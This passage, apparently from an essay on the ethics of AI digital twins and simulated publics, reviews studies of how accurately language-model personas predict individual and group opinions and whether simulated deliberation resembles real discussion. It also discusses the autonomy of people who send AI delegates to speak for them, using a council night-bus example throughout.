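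| Source of the answers | Matches | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
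| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

A simulation based only on someone's demographics is hardly more accurate than one that treats everybody alike, even though a normalised accuracy of 0.76 sounds respectable. Adding an interview makes it considerably more accurate. With both the interview and the survey answers, the simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between treating everybody alike and predicting people as well as they predict themselves.

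The twins were worse at predicting what people do. Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an average error of 0.28.

### Twins as funhouse mirrors

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Each digital twin's prompt contained all of one person's answers. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with both people from the dataset and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article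 or apply for a certain job.

The accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. Random answers averaged 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with an empty prompt, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts about the person, and 0.748 with all the data on the person. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts therefore made no significant difference.

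The extra answers did help the twins reflect differences between people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20 with the full prompt, 0.15 with demographics only and 0.08 with the empty prompt. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without the answers becoming more accurate. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. From demographics, the model answers 3 for both. From the full data, it answers 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the model now ranks the two people correctly. Even so, 0.20 is a weak correlation, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

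The twins' average answers differed from people's average answers by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying ten people would give roughly the same error. A council that buys thousands of twins of this quality might therefore learn as much about cleaners' average views by phoning ten cleaners.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions behind these results:

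- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with an empty prompt than to those of its own human.
- *Stereotyping.* The twins' answers were closer still to those the model gave from demographics alone.
- *Representation bias.* Twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, strong political views, or unusually high or low religious attendance.
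- *Ideological bias.* The twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were readier to accept hiring algorithms. They also found online targeting less intrusive. An operator who asks Ana's twin whether she would mind being simulated may therefore get too convenient an answer.
- *Hyper-rationality.* The twins knew too much and reasoned too well. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they missed some well-known human biases unless the test was a famous one that the model had probably met in training.

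### Why the results look so different

Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from how they score accuracy. The first version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for a normalised accuracy of 0.85, while Peng and colleagues lead with a correlation of 0.20. The same twins could produce both numbers. The normalised accuracy is high partly because many survey answers are easy to predict, whoever is answering. Those easy answers don't raise the correlation, which measures only how well the twins capture differences between people on a given question.

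Correlations can mislead in the same way. Peng and colleagues note that the earlier study calculated its correlations across questions for each participant. Suppose nearly everyone in town wants clean buses and nobody wants higher fares. A twin given only this information will rate clean buses high and higher fares low, and so will Ana. Its answers will correlate well with hers even though it has no information about her in particular.

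The questions also differed. An interview about someone's life and opinions gives a model a lot to work with when the survey asks about religion, family or trust in institutions. It offers much less help with a new experiment on, say, luxury goods. Park and colleagues found no benefit from richer data in the economic games, which fits this explanation. So does a test in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. A simulated poll came within about two points of a real one on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.)

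Better models may explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and replacing it with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the overall results. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and reproduced several of the distortions Peng and colleagues had found, in simulations given little information. But twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. They also agreed more with the person than with a demographic stereotype. This is good evidence that twins can pick up individual views on familiar survey subjects. Finding out how far that ability extends would require testing interview-based twins on Peng and colleagues' new questions.

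A proposal to replace a night bus with a bookable minibus is more like a new question than a familiar one. Even if Ana's twin has a normalised accuracy of 0.92 on the General Social Survey, the council should not assume that it predicts her view of the minibus equally well.

### Errors about groups

Simulations of groups are less accurate than the best twins. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. An officer who asks a model for a cleaner's view may therefore get a less accurate picture of what cleaners think than one who looks up the average view of the whole town.

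The Pew Research Center compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), published in September, concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the simulated respondents caricatured demographic groups by exaggerating the differences between them. They also disagreed too little overall, and some answers looked nearly universal.

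Other tests found that models made groups look too *similar*. Verasight's simulation pulled Democrats, Republicans and independents towards an even split. As a result, it was off by more than ten points for each group, compared with 6.6 points for the public as a whole. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models reproduced differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most of all between religions and ethnic origins. Operators who add someone's religion to a prompt are therefore handling specially protected data to make comparisons that models get badly wrong.

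Ratto's results suggest that both patterns are real, because the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Different models also misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. An operator therefore can't fix the problem by moving all the groups' simulated answers further apart or closer together. Ratto also found that models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, which the council needs to know about when it decides whose bus service to cut.

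A simulation can match people's average answers and still understate how much they differ. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, ChatGPT's average answers came close to those of a major American election survey, but they varied less than real people's. Getting the mix of personas right doesn't solve this. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), a synthetic population can match the real one exactly by sex, age and region and still give biased results if people within each category answer differently from their simulated counterparts.

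*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) offers two explanations for why language models get identity groups wrong. First, text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, so a model that learns to associate words with "blind person" learns from what sighted people write about blindness as well as from blind people's own accounts. Second, models learn to produce likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer over the range of answers its members would give.

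One study compared four models with 3,200 human participants, covering 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers, and they varied less than the members' answers did. Prompting with a name common in a group instead of the group's label improved the portrayals, and settings that make a model's output more random added variety, but neither removed the problem. These models are now old, but the explanation doesn't depend on their age, and the 2026 studies still find similar errors.

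The prompt can also cause caricature. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models react to every demographic field in the prompt, even where real people's answers show no such effect. If an officer describes a persona as a poor woman who works nights, each of those facts tends to affect the model's answer, although a real cleaner's view of the timetable may have nothing to do with her sex.

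Operators can avoid some of this by not simulating individuals when they only want a total. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports on a comparison with 996 Americans, in which simulating individuals from demographics gave three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model to estimate the distribution directly. Prolific recruits human participants for research, so it too has a commercial interest, but operators can follow this advice without paying for anything. A council officer who wants to know how cleaners are split over the minibus should ask the model for percentages and treat the reply as a guess, because answers from a hundred simulated cleaners would look like survey results.

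### The wrong of misquoting a person

Suppose the twin tells the council that Ana would accept the minibus when she wouldn't. She may lose her bus, but she would have a complaint even if the council ignored the twin, because her name is now attached to a view she rejects. Colleagues may blame her for it, and if she later objects to the minibus, she will seem to have changed her mind. She also has to spend time correcting a statement she never made.

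If a friend of Ana's tells the council, "I think she'd be fine with a minibus", and is mistaken, the friend hasn't necessarily done wrong, because she was openly guessing. A twin that says "I would be fine with a minibus" presents the guess as Ana's own words, much as the Arizona video did with Pelkey. Its operator is like a journalist who puts quotation marks around what a source would probably have said. This is wrong even if the invented quotation turns out to be accurate, because readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody spoke those words.

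The best ordinary twin in the study by Park and colleagues matched 72.8% of people's answers. If its errors were independent, the chance that ten statements in a row would all match would be about 4%. A twin that speaks at length will therefore almost certainly misquote the person somewhere, and its operator won't know where.

At the participants' own rate of 79.5%, even Ana herself would repeat all ten of her earlier answers only about one time in ten. But both answers would be hers, and she could explain what changed. Nobody at the meeting could notice if the twin contradicted her.

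### The wrong of misdescribing a group

A simulation that flattens the differences within a group can wrong people without misquoting anyone. A persona that says cleaners want safer streets may be right about most of them. It attributes nothing to Dev, a cleaner who thinks the bus is a waste of money, but the council now believes that cleaners agree with each other. If Dev turns up and disagrees, council members may take him for a crank or doubt that he speaks from experience.

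The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Wang and colleagues place flattening in this tradition, because people with power have often decided what marginalised groups think without listening to them. Flattening and caricature can lead to this injustice by giving listeners a false picture of a group, which they then use to judge its real members. Ana could suffer this injustice if a councillor hears the persona's moving defence of the one o'clock bus, which Ana doesn't need, and decides that she is not a typical cleaner.

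A poll reporting that "60% of cleaners want to keep the bus" leaves out detail, as every summary does, but the council can still see that 40% did not give that answer. A single persona speaking as "a cleaner" does not show how many cleaners disagree with it. An operator could reduce the wrong by making disagreement visible, for instance by having the persona add that some colleagues would rather have higher wages than a bus. That would help only if the disagreement were real, and operators usually learn what cleaners disagree about by talking to some of them.

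### Is unequal error a further injustice?

Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. One objection is that simulations work worst for the people officials already hear from least. An operator is also most tempted to simulate these people, because they are hard to recruit for surveys and meetings.

The equality argument has a weakness that philosophers call the *levelling-down objection*. A council might understand the views of 70% of car owners and 50% of cleaners, then use simulations that raise these figures to 90% and 60%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 30, but the council would understand both groups better. If inequality alone made this unjust, the council could remove the injustice by making its simulations of car owners less accurate, which would help no one.

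That reply works for decisions in which one group's gain doesn't harm the others, such as rewriting a confusing leaflet. It is much weaker when groups compete. If the council must divide one transport budget between parking and buses, a more detailed case for car owners may win them money that would otherwise have gone to the night bus. Understanding everyone better can then lead the council to leave cleaners worse off. Ratto's results also cast doubt on whether the council would understand everyone better, since personas that do worse than the survey average may leave it understanding cleaners less well than before.

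Unequal accuracy doesn't always show that a model is biased. In the study by Park and colleagues, accuracy differed by up to 5.2 percentage points between political groups when the twins had interviews and survey answers. Participants' own consistency differed by the same amount, so some of the inequality comes from how consistently people answer the questions. Normalised accuracy corrects for this by dividing a twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency, but it can hide problems with the questions. If cleaners answer inconsistently because the questions make little sense for someone who works at night, dividing by their low consistency raises the twin's score without making the twin more useful to them.

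The same study shows that operators can often reduce the inequality. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between education groups. With interviews and survey answers, the gap fell to 2.7 points, smaller than the 3.5-point gap in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. An operator who sells cheap personas of poor people, when better information would have made them about as accurate as everyone else's, is choosing to let poor people bear the errors. This is an injustice on top of each misquotation, at least where the groups compete for the same money or attention.

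### Human proxies also make mistakes

A defender of simulations can reply that people who speak for others are often wrong too, and are still allowed to do so. The best evidence is *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), in which David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies. Patients said what treatment they would want in various situations, and their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them beforehand.

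If patients repeated 80% of their own answers, these relatives would have a normalised accuracy of 0.85, the same as the twin in the worked example. But many of the medical questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. In the study by Park and colleagues, random guesses matched only 35% of answers. Compared with guessing, a good twin therefore looks rather better than a spouse. This comparison is rough, because choosing whether to accept a feeding tube is very different from answering a survey about institutions.

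Relatives also make biased errors. Angela Fagerlin, Peter Ditto and colleagues found in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001) that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. The objection that a digital twin fills gaps with assumptions therefore applies to relatives too.

Surrogates have to decide and are wrong about a third of the time, so simulations don't have to be perfect to be useful evidence for them. But people's errors vary more than a model's. One daughter projects her own fear of hospitals onto her mother, while another projects her faith in doctors, and across a thousand families some of these errors cancel out. A company that runs a thousand digital twins on one model may repeat the same error a thousand times. In Verasight's test, increasing the number of simulated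 people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

People may also prefer a human proxy for reasons other than accuracy. Ana might want her daughter to decide about a feeding tube, even if software would predict her wishes better, because her daughter will have to live with the decision. Ana has no such relationship with a firm that bought her interview.

The hospital comparison helps the council least of all, because the council can still ask Ana.

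## Whether simulated discussion resembles real deliberation

A poll of simulated people is meant to show what a group thinks now. Operators can also have simulated representatives debate one another and report the result as what people would conclude after discussion. In the night-bus case, a council officer might have six simulated cleaners discuss the bookable minibus, then tell the council that cleaners dislike the idea at first but accept it after discussing it.

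Agents that reproduce a population's survey answers perfectly may still not deliberate as its members would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for simulating a population's deliberation. The agents must start with the population's opinions, and what they say to one another must shape what they conclude. A transcript can't show that the second condition holds, because an agent that writes "you've convinced me" might have changed its answer whatever the others said.

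### The Deliberative Reason Index

It is hard to measure whether a discussion improved people's thinking when the question has no correct answer. Counting how many people agree at the end doesn't work, since they may agree because they are tired or one person dominated. Some political scientists look instead for *meta-consensus*, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options. People can share this understanding and still disagree sharply about what to do.

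The *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI) is a measure of meta-consensus. Before and after a discussion, participants rate their agreement with a set of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and rank a few policy options. As Flechtner (2026) writes it in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the index is

$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\big|\rho_s(C_i,C_j)-\rho_s(P_i,P_j)\big|$$

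$C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings of the considerations and $P_i$ is their ranking of the options. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs of participants and $n_p$ is the number of pairs, which is ten for a group of five. $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put things in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The vertical bars give the absolute value of each gap, so that gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out.

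Suppose Ana and Ben have a correlation of 0.6 on the considerations and 0.2 on the options. They largely agree about what matters, but this does little to bring their preferred plans together. With only one pair, the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If discussion raises their correlation on the options to 0.5, the DRI rises to 0.8. Carla and Dev disagree about nearly everything, with a correlation of −0.7 on both lists, and they score a perfect 1 because their disagreement about the bus matches their disagreement about what matters. (Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but the formula goes lower if a pair's two correlations differ by more than 1.)

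*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 19 real forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. The size of the rise depended on the conditions, most of all on whether the group was built in a way that activated norms of good discussion.

A high DRI can also be meaningless. If five copies of one agent give identical answers, their correlations on both lists are 1, so their DRI is 1 before any discussion. Anyone who uses the index on AI agents therefore also needs to measure how much the agents differed at the start.

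### Agents in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on twelve topics, including climate policy and the replacement of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The agents discussed each topic for two rounds and completed the DRI survey before and after. Flechtner tested eleven configurations of models with three sets of instructions and ran each combination five times per topic, for a total of 1,980 runs. Under one set of instructions, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion, to show how much their answers changed on their own.

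The agents' discussions scored almost as high as human ones on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement with others, averaging 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But when the prompt explained in detail how to deliberate, the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The gains were largest on concrete local questions, especially the bridge. The effect was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, though twelve topics are too few for firm conclusions about any one of them.

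Flechtner also measured the average distance between two participants' complete sets of answers. In human groups, this distance started at 18.8 and fell to 17.6. In groups of agents, it started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, and rose slightly to between 6.8 and 6.9. Combining models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5.

The agents' divergence was small, about 4% to 6%, so it shouldn't be given much weight. Their low starting diversity is a more serious problem. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions, and when they seemed to disagree, they were usually elaborating different parts of the same view. They hardly ever had to work out how to live with someone who wants the opposite, as people in an assembly must.

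Flechtner tested whether giving each agent a different persona would fix this, in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics. He sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their views, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each agent one description. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve.

The personas also changed differently from people. On these topics, human participants came to agree more about the considerations (their average correlation rose by 0.08) and the options (by 0.10). The personas' agreement rose by 0.07 on considerations but did not change on options. This pattern fits agents that concede each other's points and then rank the policies as they did before. It fits less well with Flechtner's suggestion that the models adjust their values to match their policy preferences, because that would normally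 bring the two lists into line and raise the DRI, which did not happen.

These personas were not very realistic opponents either. Flechtner built each description from the five considerations that most set a cluster apart, which can easily produce a caricature. Some clusters contained a single person, so one unusual citizen out of 29 got as many seats as a cluster of 14.

The agents may also have changed their positions less because the second survey showed each one its previous answers. Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's position makes it much less likely to change. The experiments also used models that are about a year old, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models might deliberate better, but Jang and colleagues' study of several recent models gives little reason to expect them to simulate a public well.

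### Agents that change their minds alone

Jang and colleagues at KAIST and Seoul National University started with 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. With the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of survey respondents by an average of 31 percentage points. For example, nearly all the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, but only 61% of respondents did. Where one demographic group favoured a position more than another in the surveys, the personas reversed the difference slightly more often than they reproduced it. The other five models had average errors of 23 to 31 points.

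The researchers then put the personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. After each round, every agent privately chose a side. Between 35% and 50% of agents switched sides, and on six of the seven questions with balanced groups, the even split turned into a clear majority. The agents also responded to one another more as the debates went on. A council officer reading these transcripts would probably conclude that the arguments had changed the agents' minds.

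To test this, the researchers ran the same agents in *sealed monologues*. Each agent still made three statements and chose a side after each, but it could see only its own statements. With five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same positions as in the debates. On whether to support families with tax benefits or cash, GPT-6-sol's groups ended up almost unanimously for cash whether or not the agents could see each other's statements. Judges from other model families also rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for justification and respect.

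Hearing others did make some difference. Only one question had really divided GPT-6-sol's personas: whether to tackle environmental problems with legal penalties or voluntary efforts. On that question, an average of 2.5 out of six agents favoured penalties after a debate, compared with 1.95 after a monologue. But the model also changed 16% of its answers when the researchers asked again with no statements in between. A changed answer in a transcript may therefore come from another agent's argument, the agent's own earlier statements or chance.

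The sealed monologues show that an operator can't credit the outcome to discussion without running a similar control. They don't prove that the agents are unlike people, because people also change their minds alone, for instance after reading about an issue.

One line in the prompt also strongly affected how many agents switched sides. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents switched when the operator never told them which side they had started on, but almost none did when the first speaking prompt stated their side. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly. The officer could therefore make simulated cleaners look open-minded or stubborn by leaving out or adding a sentence, and the council could not tell from the discussion which description fits real cleaners.

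### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a *deliberative poll*, in which a panel of citizens studies an issue, discusses it and answers the same questions before and after. The panel had to advise whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues tested simulated discussion by comparing it with the panel's.

The study used 498 agents built from real respondents' first survey records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those choosing a side who chose "resume". The last column comes from separate runs in which agents could not hear each other.

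| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

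The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. The models had information about the real poll's result, but this did not explain the mismatch, since no model came more than two points closer to the panel when the researchers gave the reactors a fictional name.

The percentages leave out undecided people, so the real panel appears to have hardly changed. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. As people made up their minds, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. When the researchers allowed the agents to reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% of them were undecided at the start, depending on the model.

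The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. All six models gave an argument less weight when it was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no source. This makes them a poor basis for simulating an assembly, because its members are there to listen to each other.

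The comparison is limited because the real panel had three days of discussion with experts and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three statements each. Each agent was also based on only five facts about a person. Twins based on long interviews would probably start closer to people's real opinions. But an interview mostly records what someone already thinks, so a separate test would still be needed of whether the twins' opinions change when those people's do.

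### Changes of mind that nobody had

Suppose the officer reports that "after discussion, cleaners accepted the minibus because it would stop closer to their homes". The officer is attributing a reason and a change of mind to cleaners, though no cleaner considered that reason or changed her mind. This is worse than getting their current opinion wrong, because people rightly give more weight to a view someone has reached after hearing the other side, and the officer is claiming that weight even though the cleaners never had the discussion.

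The claim is also hard for Ana to answer. If the officer had merely misreported her opinion, she could correct him by telling the council what she thinks. But if she objects to the minibus now, a councillor can reply that cleaners come to support it once they have thought it through. Her objection looks like a sign that she hasn't thought enough, and she can't prove otherwise without a real discussion.

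People who change their minds in a public decision are often making a concession. Ana might accept the minibus if the council guaranteed a pick-up at 4.40. If a simulated cleaner gives way, the council can treat the concession as made without offering anything in return.

Deliberative polls face a similar objection, because their organisers present the panel's conclusion as what the whole country would think if it had deliberated. Most South Koreans never attended the Shin-Kori discussions, but those who did can explain what persuaded them. The organisers infer how others would probably respond from real changes of mind in a sample of the public, and critics can question whether the sample was fair. The operator of a simulation has to infer the changes of mind as well.

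A simulation that reliably predicted the results of real discussions would be useful evidence about what people would conclude. The officer could then cite the simulation's record of past predictions and say that cleaners would probably accept the minibus after discussion, but not that they had accepted it.

### Testing the design of an assembly

Simulated discussion might instead help organisers plan a real one. In *A replica for our democracies?*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025) propose a digital twin of an entire deliberative body, such as a citizens' assembly, to try out its rules. To avoid surveillance, they recommend "noisy" twins made of personas, hypothetical people with realistic statistical characteristics, rather than copies of individual members.

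They argue that organisers can't learn enough from real assemblies alone. Assemblies are expensive, each takes place in its own political circumstances, and nobody can rerun one with a different voting rule. Laboratory experiments are easier to repeat, but participants may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. In a simulation, an organiser can change one rule and keep everything else the same.

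The organiser could compare ways of recruiting members, different numbers of rounds, or majority voting with a search for consensus. Novelli and colleagues think designers mostly need real data for rules about what happens afterwards, such as whether to publish a full report. They would first adjust the model until it reproduced a known event, such as last year's participatory budget, and then check it against separate data.

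The Shin-Kori results show why that check matters. None of the six models reproduced the panel's final result, so an organiser should not trust them to predict how an extra round of discussion would have changed that result. Adjusting a model until it matches one assembly's result doesn't solve the problem, because it may match for the wrong reasons.

A simulation is more useful for questions that don't depend on persuasion. If one in twenty night-shift workers accepts an invitation, the council needs to invite about 200 to fill ten seats. If a third of them then drop out because the sessions start at nine in the morning, it needs to invite about 300 or change the starting time. Organisers can work this out from records of past attendance, and a simulation can combine many such constraints without predicting what anyone will say.

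In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) apply the idea to public transport. They note that real public meetings tend to over-represent older people, richer people and car owners, and that the same meeting cannot be repeated with different people. They therefore drew meetings of eight from a pool of 64 personas, with mixes such as affluent seniors or people who depend on buses. The personas criticised and voted on route plans, and a planning agent revised the plans in response.

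On average, the mix of people made little difference to the resulting network, although representative groups tended to do better on fairness and on avoiding especially bad outcomes. The simulation can't show a bus company that attendance at its meetings is unimportant. If the personas sound as alike as the agents in Flechtner's study, changing who is in the room would have little effect in the simulation even if it mattered a great deal in reality. Cho and Wu say they are testing how sensitive the process is and are not aiming for "behavioral realism". Their method can help planners find weaknesses in a procedure.

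### Surfacing arguments

Flechtner proposes using language models as *tools* that support people's reasoning, not as *epistemic agents* whose contributions count as reasoning in their own right. He would accept models that summarise information, translate, or prompt participants to consider something they may have missed, all of which leave the deliberating to the participants.

Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, also want simulations to support human judgement without replacing it. They suggest using them to train facilitators and to consult on urgent policies. Training fits the evidence well, since a trainee needs a plausible conversation to practise on and nobody takes its conclusion for public opinion. The trainer may have to ask for difficult characters, though, because Flechtner's agents were hardly ever disrespectful or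 sarcastic. Urgent consultation is riskier because an official too rushed to ask the public also has no time to check whether the agents represent it accurately.

A simulation can more safely attribute reasons to an organisation that has published its own. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) proposes agents that draw on a structured record of a political party's past decisions and statements, so a reader can trace an answer back to that record. The paper suggests that the agents might still represent left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative ones.

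The most promising use for the council is to find arguments. In the debates Jang and colleagues ran, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first statement and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. An argument can be worth considering whoever thought of it, so this use doesn't require the agents to share the public's opinions or persuade each other. The officer may not need a debate. To check, he could compare its arguments with those a model lists when asked for the case on each side.

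Jang and colleagues say they could not test this use directly, because their surveys recorded people's opinions but not their arguments. The agents may also miss the same things every time. If the officer runs the minibus debate fifty times and no agent mentions the 4.40, cleaners may still object to losing it. If he showed the list to a few cleaners and asked what was missing, Ana could tell him about the 4.40 in a minute or two.

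## The autonomy of people who delegate their voice

Ana cannot attend the meeting, so she sends her delegate. She chose it, told it her views and can correct it, which answers many of the objections to the firm's twin. But the delegate may still commit her to opinions she has never formed, or change her opinions without her noticing.

### What autonomy requires

To be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into *competence*, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and *authenticity*, acting on desires and values that are one's own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is one's own if one wants to act on it. A smoker who wishes the craving would go away lacks autonomy about smoking, though perhaps not about anything else.

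A person can endorse a desire and still not be autonomous, because whatever distorted the desire may also have distorted the endorsement. Requiring her to endorse that endorsement as well leads to an infinite regress. Some philosophers, including John Christman, avoid this by also asking how she came to have the desire. For someone who delegates her voice, autonomy therefore means governing herself by views she has formed and would endorse on reflection.

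Consenting to a delegate does not guarantee this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people give agents vague instructions in ordinary language, and so hand over much of the authority to decide how to carry out a task. If Ana says "tell them I need the night bus", the delegate has to decide whether to plead, bargain or threaten to call the newspaper. She might reject its choice even though she agreed to let it choose. Approving the result at the end doesn't fully solve this problem. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

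Ana might even tell her delegate to handle every council matter and never report back. On a *procedural* account of autonomy, she is still autonomous if she chose this freely and thoughtfully. Other philosophers reply that people who live under someone else's control do not govern themselves, however voluntarily they accepted it. The procedural account seems better here, since it doesn't imply that everyone who leaves politics to a trusted union lacks autonomy. But it shows only that Ana chose the arrangement. If the delegate then opposes higher parking charges, that is not her view, because she has never thought about them.

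### The case for delegation

Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, begin with decisions that people miss, such as a tenants' committee approving a rent increase. Their case for delegates can be put as an argument about autonomy:

1. Many decisions affect people who will have no part in them.
2. People govern themselves more fully when their views influence the decisions that affect them.
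3. A delegate can bring a person's views to a decision the person would otherwise miss.
4. So delegates can increase people's autonomy.

One objection to the first premise is that people often miss decisions because of how organisers run them. The council could hold its meeting before Ana's shift, but she still could not attend every meeting that affects her. The premise is weaker for people who would have come themselves but send a delegate to save an evening.

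The second premise assumes that people have views on the decisions in question. If Ana's delegate joins a discussion of library opening hours because she once mentioned liking books, she gains influence over the library without governing herself any more than before.

The third premise holds only if Ana's delegate can get her views across, and that depends partly on things unrelated to those views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents spoke for simulated people and divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a simulated person's wishes if that person had told the agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. If Ana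 asks her delegate to be brief and cooperative, she may get less of what she wants than a neighbour whose delegate writes more and cooperates less.

The same team let 746 Americans try three ways of contributing to a budget. They spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, sent a delegate after an interview, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking, 6.9 for delegating and 6.1 for the single AI, and they rated speaking and delegating as about equally fair. This is encouraging for delegation, especially because people in Ana's position would otherwise have no part in the decision.

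But some participants disliked being represented. One reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Participants' ratings of how accurately their agents had represented them explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between delegating and speaking for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests a reason: people value taking part in some activities for its own sake. If speaking up for the night bus is one of those activities for Ana, a more accurate agent won't make up for not doing it herself.

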